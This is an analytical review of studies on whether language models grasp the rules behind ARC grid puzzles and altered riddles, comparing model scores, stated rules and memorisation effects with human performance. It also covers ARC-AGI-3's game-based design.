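Knowing what a model practised on isn't enough to determine how it solves a particular puzzle. Researchers can get more direct evidence by asking for the rule behind an answer, or by having the model use the rule for something other than filling in one grid. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and others at the Santa Fe Institute have tried both. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* examines the rules that models and people stated alongside their answers. *PotARCin* has models use the same rule in five different ways.

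### Many puzzles about one concept

*Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) used an earlier form of this approach to test a program from an ARC competition. The program had solved a puzzle in which every object moves to a red boundary, but it solved only 8% of the researchers' new puzzles about boundaries and 29% of their new puzzles about top and bottom. Solving one puzzle was therefore a poor sign that the program could handle the concept behind it.

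Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, built a larger collection on this plan. They chose 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote ten puzzles for each. Every puzzle has three test grids, for 480 test items in all. The researchers kept the puzzles fairly easy for people. With three attempts per item, people solved between 83% and 97% of the items, depending on the concept. GPT-4 solved between 3% and 33%.

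Newer models score much closer to people. Beger and colleagues gave the 480 items to three reasoning models from 2025, writing each grid as rows of digits and counting only the first answer. OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% right, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 60.2%, which rises to 72.5% if grids in the wrong format count. People had got 73% right on their first attempt. Each model also had to state the rule it had found.

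### One puzzle, two rules

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is a single cell. The intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle of the row, and a human participant described it in almost those words. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by their code numbers and take the second smallest. If there was only one such colour, the rule was to take that one. Gemini gave a very similar rule, and both models produced the right cell.

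These rows, made up for illustration, show how that can happen. The digits are colour codes.

```
             Input          Output
Example 1    1 1 4 1 1      4
Example 2    2 5 8          5
Test         3 3 7 3 3      ?
```

In the first example, 4 is in the middle and is also the only colour that occurs once. In the second, all three colours occur once, and 5 is both the middle cell and the second-smallest number. Both rules give 7 for the test row, but for a row such as 8 2 5, the intended rule gives 2 and Claude's gives 5. That row has the same colours as the second example in a different order, so a solver who had understood "middle" would have no trouble with it.

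Beger and colleagues found several other kinds of unintended rule. In one puzzle, Claude had to identify the shape at the bottom of an overlapping pile. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which makes some sense because the shapes on top hide parts of the ones below. This rule fits the examples and all three of the puzzle's test grids, so even extra test grids would not have exposed it. In another puzzle, the output could plausibly be only a line along the top or a line down the right side. A solver that notices this will be right about half the time by guessing, without knowing what decides between them.

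### How often models used other rules

The researchers compared each stated rule with the designers' own. They labelled it intended if it captured the designers' concept, unintended if it fitted the examples in another way, and incorrect if it didn't fit the examples. The table shows only the rules behind correct answers. The models received the puzzles as text and could run Python code.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Could not classify |
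|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because some people gave no rule, or one too vague to judge (last column). If all of those people had used unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, because people often explain a sound idea badly. Excluding those answers, the human figure is about 9%. People probably used the intended concepts more often than the models did, but the size of the difference is hard to estimate.

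The human data have other limits. Moskvichev and colleagues asked for a rule only after a correct answer, so we don't know what rules people had in mind when they answered incorrectly. They also excluded 55 of 482 participants who gave no explanation or a nonsensical one. All 55 came from one of the study's two recruitment sites, and Beger and colleagues describe their human data as coming from the other, so the exclusions may not have affected the comparison. A more serious problem is that people saw coloured pictures while the models read digits. A person looking at a red and a blue cell is unlikely to wonder which colour is the larger number. Nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would use such shortcuts too.

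The answers that o3 got wrong add something that the 27% figure leaves out. Converted into counts, the study's percentages give this picture for the same 480 items:

| o3's stated rule | Items | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 264 (96%) |
| Unintended | 137 | 76 (55%) |
| Incorrect | 65 | 23 (35%) |
| Could not classify | 3 | 0 |

o3 answered 76% of the items correctly but stated the intended rule for 57%. Nearly half of the unintended rules led to a wrong grid, so checking the grids caught many of the shortcuts. The choice of rule may have mattered less than this suggests, because o3 may have found the intended rule mostly in puzzles that were easy anyway.

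Unintended rules were also more common for some concepts than others. In the puzzles about overlapping shapes, they made up about 71% of the models' rules that fitted the examples, compared with an average of 30% across all concepts. Few of the models' rules for these puzzles mentioned depth. More generally, people's rules more often contained words such as "shape" and "line", and the models' rules words such as "cell", "row" and "value". This fits the earlier finding by Johnson and colleagues that people build ARC answers one object at a time, although part of the difference may again come from giving the models digits.

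### Does the stated rule explain the answer?

A model could solve a puzzle using one rule and then describe a different one. To check for this, Beger and colleagues compared each rule with the grid the model gave alongside it. In the text version, counting both right and wrong answers, the rule accurately described the grid in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's.

The check is strongest for wrong answers. If a model states an unintended rule and then draws the wrong grid that this rule predicts, it is unlikely to have reached that grid through the intended rule. Gemini did something like this in a puzzle whose intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Its stated rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two, and its grid was wrong. When the two rules predict the same grid, a match between the stated rule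 and the grid is much weaker evidence, because the model may have found the answer first and made up a rule to fit it, much as people in Maier's two-string experiment left out the hint that had helped them.

Deciding whether a rule captures a concept also takes judgement. When four reviewers independently labelled the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. That agreement is high enough to support the overall pattern, but not to establish a difference of a few percentage points.

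The models were less consistent than the reviewers. The researchers ran 48 of the items three times, and each model's rules got the same label in all three runs for only about 55% of the items, though the overall share of each label barely changed. An unintended rule in one run therefore doesn't show that a model can't find the intended one. Across four text settings, which varied the reasoning effort and access to Python, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 items. Several people tried each item, and at least one of them stated the intended rule for 476.

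### The same puzzles as pictures

The models did far worse when they received the puzzles as images. None of the three got more than 7% right without Python. Access to Python raised o3's score to 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing code to read the grids, but Claude and Gemini stayed below 7%.

The models' rules were better than these scores suggest. With pictures and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the items, Gemini for 23.5% and Claude for 14.4%. o3 had the intended rule for 192 items but drew the right grid for only 98 of them. In the text version, it had the intended rule for 275 items and got the grid right for 264. With pictures, the models often misjudged the size of the grid, put an object slightly out of place or mixed up the colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in about half of o3's picture answers and about three quarters of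 Gemini's.

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments that support the same conclusion. The researchers used three sets of visual puzzles similar to ARC and had a model describe each image in words before trying to solve the puzzle. Scores rose substantially, mostly because the models misread the images less often. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one did the reasoning, the pair did almost as well as the strong model working directly from the images. The researchers conclude that perception, more than reasoning, limits scores on these puzzles. But writing a good description may already require some of the reasoning. Someone who describes a grid as "a small square inside a large one" has already identified the objects and the relation that matter.

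A low score on picture puzzles is thus weak evidence that a model can't find rules.

### An unintended rule is still a discovery

Beger and colleagues don't count unintended rules as mistakes, and a solver with no ready method for a puzzle uses fluid reasoning whichever rule it finds. Some of o3's unintended rules were elaborate. For a puzzle whose answer is one copy of a repeating pattern, it worked out a five-step procedure that removes the background, finds the shortest repeating stretch in each row and then does the same for the columns. The model seems unlikely to have simply recognised a familiar type of ARC puzzle, since the usual ARC solution would have been much shorter.

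However, the researchers noticed that models used the same few techniques for many different concepts, and they describe these techniques as a general-purpose toolbox. Examples include drawing a rectangle around a shape, checking a cell's neighbours and tracing a path to the edge of the grid. A solver that tries familiar tools until one fits the examples is partly relying on prior matching.

A rule about colour numbers won't help a model recognise "middle" or "underneath" in other settings. Beger and colleagues allow that unusual patterns can be welcome, for instance in scientific data, but a person working with the model would need to know that it had found a different pattern from the one they had in mind.

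### Potemkin understanding

A model may also state a rule correctly and still be unable to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this failure after Potemkin villages, façades that looked like real settlements. Their argument starts with exams, which can test understanding of a concept with only a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

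Their definition treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example or statement as valid or invalid, with *f\** as the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on all of *S* also agrees with it everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with *f\** on all of *S* but not everywhere. An exam that accurately tests people's understanding can therefore give misleading results for a model.

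Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, write new ones and edit existing ones. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got about 28% of the classification questions wrong, compared with 50% for guessing, and failed about 40% of the writing and editing tasks.

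The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers never measured how often people fail the same tasks. It also criticises them for doubling the error rates, and halves the rates for all three tasks to correct this. But the paper describes doubling only the classification rate, so the post's figures for the other two tasks are probably too low. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that language models generalise badly, and its author doubts that people would fail as often.

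Research on mathematics teaching supports the objection about people. *Concept image and concept definition in mathematics* describes students whose working ideas of limits and continuity conflicted with the formal theory. The people who could repeat the necklace solution but not adapt it are another example. People can therefore pass a keystone question without understanding. Only a human comparison could show whether models do this more often.

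### Five uses of one rule

*PotARCin* applies the idea to ARC, where the rule is new to the solver and a computer can check every answer. One of its puzzles uses a grid of three rows, each with one grey cell. The grey cell's position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. Here # stands for grey, and we assume that left means red, middle means yellow and right means green.

```
Input       Output
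. . #       G G G
. # .       Y Y Y
# . .       R R R
```

*PotARCin* adds five tasks to the ordinary ARC test:

| Use | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Write a program that carries out the rule | The program colours each row by the position of its grey cell |
| Classify | Judge whether each of five pairs follows the rule | It rejects a pair in which a grey cell on the left gives a green row |
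| Generate | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | Grey cells left, left and right give red, red and green rows |
| Edit | Repair a faulty pair | It changes the one row with the wrong colour |
| Invert | Find an input that would give a certain output | For red, green and red rows, it puts the grey cells left, right and left |

The tasks differ in how hard they are to pass by luck. A program must work on roughly 300 grids, while the inversion task requires only one correct input. In the classification task, a model must get all five judgements right. Some of the faulty pairs contain wrong answers that people gave in the H-ARC study, and models generally found these the hardest to reject.

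The researchers ran five models from 2026 twice on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, because models may have trained on the public ones. The table shows how often each model produced the right grid in the ordinary test and how often it passed all five additional tasks.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, right grid | ARC-AGI-1, all five uses | P-ARC, right grid | P-ARC, all five uses |
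|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

Anyone who has to pass five tests will fail at least one of them more often than they fail any single test. Gemini's success rates on the five uses of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles were 79.2%, 75.9%, 88.0%, 85.8% and 88.2%. If passing one had nothing to do with passing another, it would pass all five on

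0.792 × 0.759 × 0.880 × 0.858 × 0.882 ≈ 40%

of the puzzles. The researchers call this the independence baseline. Gemini's actual figure was 58.2%, and all the other models beat their baselines too, because a puzzle that is easy for one use tends to be easy for the others. So the fall from 89.1% to 58.2% doesn't by itself show that Gemini lacked the rules. A person who got each use right 90% of the time, with slips at random, would pass all five on 59% of the puzzles. Nobody has measured how people actually do.

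The PotARCin team ran a fairer test on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed all five uses. Testing each use once turned up at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when they tested a single use five times. Without the generation task, whose results were less stable, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, which would show up in almost any test repeated often enough.

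Differences between models are harder to explain by arithmetic, since every model faced the same five tests. Kimi had the lowest score in the ordinary test but passed all five uses almost twice as often as MiniMax. The ordinary score evidently doesn't capture some difference between the models, but that difference need not be in how well they understand the rules. For example, MiniMax lost marks for sometimes mixing ordinary text into its programs.

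The results on the new puzzles are more striking but harder to interpret. All five models did much worse on P-ARC even in the ordinary test. This could be because practice had helped them with the public puzzles or because the new puzzles were harder. The researchers think P-ARC is between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, but the only people who tried the puzzles were team members, and a puzzle qualified if one person other than its author solved it. The numbers are also small. Claude succeeded in 8 of 100 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

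Writing a program was the hardest task on P-ARC. Claude produced the right grid 64% of the time but a fully correct program only 25% of the time. The researchers attribute most of these program failures to wrong rules, because the programs usually ran and returned a wrong grid. But a programming mistake can also make a program return a wrong grid, so some may have been faulty versions of the right rule. People can also disagree about what the right rule is. Two earlier teams wrote programs to produce more examples of the grey-cell puzzle, and one extended the rule to wider grids divided into three regions. When the PotARCin team tested models' programs against that team's broader versions of the puzzles, only about 3% passed, but the examples had given the models little reason to expect such grids.

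Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort to save money, and higher settings might have raised their scores. When the researchers turned off Claude's extended thinking, its rate for all five uses on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. Neither of Beger's studies includes the models that led the ARC rankings in November 2026.

### Contradicting a correct program

The researchers also looked at cases where a model had written a program that solved all of a puzzle's original grids, and compared the program's output with the model's other answers. When those answers were wrong, the program's output matched them only 21.1% of the time on ARC-AGI-1 and 17.1% on P-ARC. The researchers conclude that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly.

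These percentages are easy to misread. A correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer, so low agreement is what one should expect. A better question is how often a model gave a wrong answer after writing a correct program. The study's counts, added up over all five models, give these rates:

| Use | Wrong answers on ARC-AGI-1 | Wrong answers on P-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Classify (each pair) | 7% | 19% |
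| Generate | 16% | 40% |
| Invert | 10% | 30% |

Across right and wrong answers, the models contradicted their own correct programs in about 8% of cases on ARC-AGI-1 and 24% on P-ARC. The P-ARC rate is high enough to matter, but it comes from fewer than 900 answers, more than 40% of them Claude's.

Each task also took place in a fresh conversation, so a model classifying a pair couldn't see the program it had written earlier and had to infer the rule again from the examples. In the ConceptARC study, models often stated different kinds of rule when they tried the same puzzle again. Some of the contradictions may therefore arise because the model found the right rule in one conversation and a different one in the next. A person who had worked out the rule would normally remember it. Researchers could test this explanation by showing a model its own correct program before asking it to classify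 or generate pairs. If the errors disappeared, the model had trouble finding the same rule every time, but if they remained, it couldn't reliably apply a rule even when it could see it.

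## Altered riddles and famous puzzles: when a familiar form triggers the wrong method

A solver who knows a good method may use it on a problem it doesn't suit, much as the habit of joining dots misleads people on the nine-dot problem. Psychologists have studied this by teaching people a method and then changing the problems so that the method is no longer useful. Researchers testing language models can skip the teaching, because the models' training data already includes many famous riddles and puzzles.

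### Luchins's water jars

In experiments Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people had to measure out a specified amount of water using three jars of fixed sizes. The table shows four problems from DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)*. The long method is to fill jar B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice.

| Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Goal | Long method (B − A − 2C) | Short method |
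|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | Works | None |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | Works | A − C |
| 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | Works | A + C |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | Fails (gives 42) | A − C |

People first solve several problems like the one in the top row, which teaches them the long method. They then tend to keep using it on problems like the next two, where a single addition or subtraction would do. The long method doesn't work on the last problem. About 64% of the people Luchins had trained failed a problem of this kind, compared with about 5% of untrained people.

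Trained people still look for alternatives. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper on how people drift away from instructions, reviews think-aloud studies in which people searched for another solution but kept starting with the wrong jar. In eye-tracking studies, people who never found the short method kept looking at the parts of the problem used in the long method.

Crooks and McNeil gave people between 0 and 40 practice problems and found that flexibility fell steadily as the number rose. But a warning can help. When Luchins told people “Don't be blind”, more than half found the A + C solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022).

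*The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* points out that a mental set can also come from problems a person met long before the experiment. A language model could likewise acquire one from earlier problems in its prompt or from its training.

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tested GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models for the first kind. They used equations such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which take some calculation, and others such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the 7s and add 5 and 9. If the models behaved like Luchins's participants, seeing the longer problems first should have made them worse at spotting the shortcut. Instead, GPT-4o's correct answers on the shortcut problems rose from two out of six to four out of six. With only six problems per condition, this is weak evidence either way.

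Research on sets acquired in training began with puzzles full of misleading clues. Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, used a round from the British quiz show *Only Connect* in which contestants sort 16 clues into four groups. In one puzzle, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like a group of historical figures, but Churchill belongs with animals from advertisements. GPT-4 did much worse than the show's contestants. These puzzles also require a lot of general knowledge, so it's unclear how much the false clues lowered its score. Pairs of nearly identical problems, one familiar and one altered, better separate the effect of misleading cues from that of missing knowledge.

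### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They call the altered version a "riddle riddle". In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

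Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, in a fresh conversation every time, and explained each answer in one sentence. One hundred adults each answered three real riddles and three altered ones.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

These figures count any answer that makes logical sense as correct. When the researchers accepted only the intended answer, people's scores fell to 36.7% and 77.4%, but people still did better on the altered riddles and models still did better on the real ones.

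Models and people also made different mistakes. Models treated the riddle as if it had a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, while people took the riddle literally in 57.6% of their wrong answers to real ones.

To test whether the models remembered the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each original's words and asked them to continue it exactly. The table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost word for word, alongside its scores.

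| Model | Riddles recited | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

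Models that recited more riddles also solved more of the original ones, but they may have been better models overall. The researchers therefore compared individual riddles, adjusting for each model's overall ability and each riddle's overall difficulty. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. A 50% chance of success would therefore rise to 59% on the original riddle and fall to 43% on the altered one.

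This is good evidence that memory caused some of the mistakes. If a riddle were just easier for a particular model to understand, that model should have done better on both versions. But a model can recite a riddle and still answer the altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited the same number of riddles, and Gemini scored more than twice as high on the altered ones.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the researchers excluded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle. The human participants therefore resembled Luchins's untrained group, while the models resembled his trained group. People who knew all 30 riddles by heart might also have missed some of the changes.

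Some of the altered riddles are also strange questions. One asks what has keys and can open locks, and the intended answer is a locksmith or anyone else with keys, though a solver could reasonably expect something cleverer. Fascendini and colleagues discuss a broader objection, that it is sensible to look for a trick if almost every question that sounds like a riddle has one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether each question needed a trick. This reply is convincing for the riddle about the cowboy who leaves on Monday, but less so for the vaguer questions.

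No model in the study used extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that do, such as o3. The researchers switched extended reasoning off for Qwen3.5, which kept running out of time, and left the other models at their default settings.

### Famous puzzles with one condition changed

Researchers have found similar drops with puzzles that call for calculation or logic. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RoR-Bench, a Chinese collection based on children's puzzles and brain teasers. One original problem asks when two cars will meet if they start 300 km apart and drive towards each other. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 got the altered version wrong even in an English translation. The Chinese wording is clear, but the translation says the cars travel in "opposite directions", which is also true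 of cars about to meet.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 well-known puzzles trivial and called the results "unpuzzles". Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variations on 25 puzzles. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 mathematics problems, including 34 from the AIME competition, and added 80 simplified puzzles.

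| Study | Altered problems | Model | Originals | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 158 text problems | o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% |
| Malek and colleagues | 97 puzzles | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| Malek and colleagues | 97 puzzles | o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | 149 puzzles | GPT-4o | Nearly perfect | 29.5% |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | 149 puzzles | o3 | Nearly perfect | 59.7% |
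| Jang and colleagues | 34 AIME problems | Qwen3-32B | 72.8% | 29.6% |

The size of these drops depends partly on how the researchers chose the problems. Yan and colleagues picked originals that leading models could solve, and scores fell by an average of 52 percentage points across all the models they tested. Of their 158 altered text problems, 32 have no solution. These were especially hard, and none of the nine models whose results the researchers highlight got more than 15% of them right.

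RoR-Bench also has 57 pairs of picture problems, many based on famous optical illusions. Three OpenAI models did better than the other models on the original pictures and worse on the altered ones. GPT-4.5, for example, scored 91.2% on the originals and 17.9% on the altered versions. Yan and colleagues read the answers and found that these three models were much more likely to name the illusion a picture came from. Naming the illusion helped with the originals but probably distracted the models from what had changed in the altered versions.

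Malek and colleagues looked for traces of the original puzzles in the models' solutions. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some algebra. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them become maroon.

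o1 correctly answered yes to the unpuzzle, but it got there by repeating the algebra from the original and finding that the proof of impossibility no longer worked. It never suggested pairing the purple and yellow chameleons. Across the 97 unpuzzles, the researchers found material wrongly carried over from the original in 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions and 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Some of those solutions still ended in the right answer, so the scores understate how often the models drew on the original.

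### When more reasoning makes things worse

Thinking for longer might help a model catch its mistake. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that reasoning models scored higher than models without extended reasoning, but they compared different models, such as o3 and GPT-4o, which also differ in other ways. Switching extended reasoning on and off in the same model is a better test.

| Model | Test | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
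|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | RoR-Bench, altered text problems | 26.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | RoR-Bench, altered text problems | 21.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Jang and colleagues' puzzles | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jang and colleagues' puzzles | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jang and colleagues' puzzles | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Extended reasoning made little difference on RoR-Bench but sometimes greatly lowered scores on Jang and colleagues' 80 puzzles. Those puzzles come from only ten basic ideas, so a few ideas that were especially hard with or without extended reasoning could account for much of the gap between the two modes.

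The models had usually understood the altered condition before they went wrong. Jang and colleagues used another language model to check the opening paragraphs of each solution for this understanding. By this measure, Qwen3-32B understood the conditions in 96% of attempts with extended reasoning and 84% without, although it got far fewer answers right with extended reasoning.

In a classic problem, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows according to the Fibonacci sequence. Jang and colleagues changed the problem so that the rabbits are permanently infertile and their number stays the same. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and returned to the Fibonacci sequence.

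The researchers also measured how far each solution strayed towards the original puzzle. They converted every paragraph into numbers that represent its meaning, then checked whether it was closer to the solution of the original or of the altered version. Their contamination ratio is

paragraphs closer to the original solution ÷ all paragraphs.

Accuracy stayed fairly steady until the ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, later paragraphs were more contaminated than earlier ones. The measure is crude, since a paragraph may resemble the original solution just because it uses the same words, but the trend fits the rabbit example.

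Stopping the model's reasoning early is not a good remedy. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its score on the originals fell from 72.8% to 28.7%.

The riddle experiment included the newest models in any of these studies, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the studies covers the models that led the ARC rankings in November 2026. Malek and colleagues found that newer models generally did better on unpuzzles, so the problem may have shrunk since these studies, but Claude Opus 4.6's 34.6% on altered riddles is a reason not to assume it has.

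### Did the models think the change was a typing error?

A model might interpret an altered puzzle correctly and still answer the original because it treats the change as a mistake by the person asking. This would often be helpful, since someone who types a famous riddle with one word wrong probably wants the answer to the original.

Some models do reason this way. In a well-known puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the probability that they collide is 3/4. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' altered version, the ants all “randomly pick the clockwise direction”, so they can't collide head-on and the intended answer is zero. Three models still answered 3/4. One response included a note interpreting the phrase as “randomly pick a direction”, while the other two calculated as if the ants had a choice and didn't mention the change. The phrase is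 odd enough that correcting it seems reasonable.

Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. The average gap between original and altered problems shrank only from 52 points to 47. If charitable correction had been the main cause and the guarantee had prevented it, most of the gap should have disappeared. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, and the researchers noticed that models given the instruction often quibbled over wording, such as what it means for a game to be "fair".

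Other hints helped somewhat more, but none came close to closing the gap:

- Jang and colleagues tried three hints on Qwen3-32B, including assurances that the problem contained no typing errors. Its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.6%.
- Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a longer prompt that ruled out memorised solutions and unstated "standard" interpretations. Scores for five open models rose by 5 to 10 points.
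- Yan and colleagues showed nine models the original problem and its solution first, which raised scores on the altered version by about 5 points, or 12.5 when they also guaranteed the wording. Showing five other altered problems with their solutions added about 10.

These experiments make it unlikely that charitable correction explains most of the failures, at least in models from 2025. They can't rule it out, because a model may disregard the assurance. Jang and colleagues describe a model that was told a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and treated that statement as a typo.

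Researchers could get a clearer answer by asking the model for two solutions, one to the question as written and one to the question the person probably meant. A model that had only been correcting an apparent mistake in the question would get the first one right. If it gave the original puzzle's answer both times, it had probably missed the change or been unable to set the familiar method aside.

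### The same logic in an unfamiliar setting

A model may also fail an altered puzzle because it can't solve the easy problem that is left. Malek and colleagues checked this by rewriting 64 unpuzzles with new settings and wording but the same logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

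| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles | Unpuzzles in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Average of all nine models tested | 68% | 52% | 62% |

All nine models did better on the altered puzzles when the setting was new, recovering on average about two thirds of the drop from the original puzzles. They could therefore do much of the reasoning they had failed to do when the wording resembled a famous puzzle. This doesn't show whether they had missed the alteration or treated it as a mistake, since a new setting removes the reason for both.

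With the new setting and unfamiliar wording, the models still failed 38% of the problems that the researchers considered obvious. Part of the improvement may come from clearer writing, because language models wrote the new versions, which the researchers then checked and edited.

A low score on altered riddles is therefore poor evidence of how well a model reasons about puzzles unlike any it has seen. ARC's designers try to write such puzzles, but models have still mistaken new ARC-AGI-3 games for familiar ones. Researchers could test for the same problem in ARC's grid puzzles by changing one condition in a public task's examples and checking whether models still apply the old rule. As a control, they could build a puzzle with the changed rule but different shapes and colours. If models solved the control but failed the altered public task, their memory of the original would be the likely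 cause.

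## ARC-AGI-3: from mistaking new games for old ones to near-perfect scores

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the grid puzzles with small video games, so researchers can replay every move a solver made instead of only checking a final answer. The best models scored below 1% at launch, and by November several scored above 97%. Replays from before and after the rise help explain it, though much of the increase came from the software around the models.

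### Games without instructions

ARC Prize built 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private, for the foundation's contest. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to send its moves.

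Each game has at least six levels. The first is a wordless tutorial, easy enough that random moves occasionally win it. Later levels introduce new rules and combine them with the old ones. A solver who passes the first level with a mistaken idea of the game is likely to struggle later, so the later levels partly check whether the solver has learned the intended rules.

The designers also tried to make it harder to match the games to familiar patterns. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They considered two of their own games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their rules. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas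 most ARC-AGI-3 games are private, so developers have much less official material to practise on.

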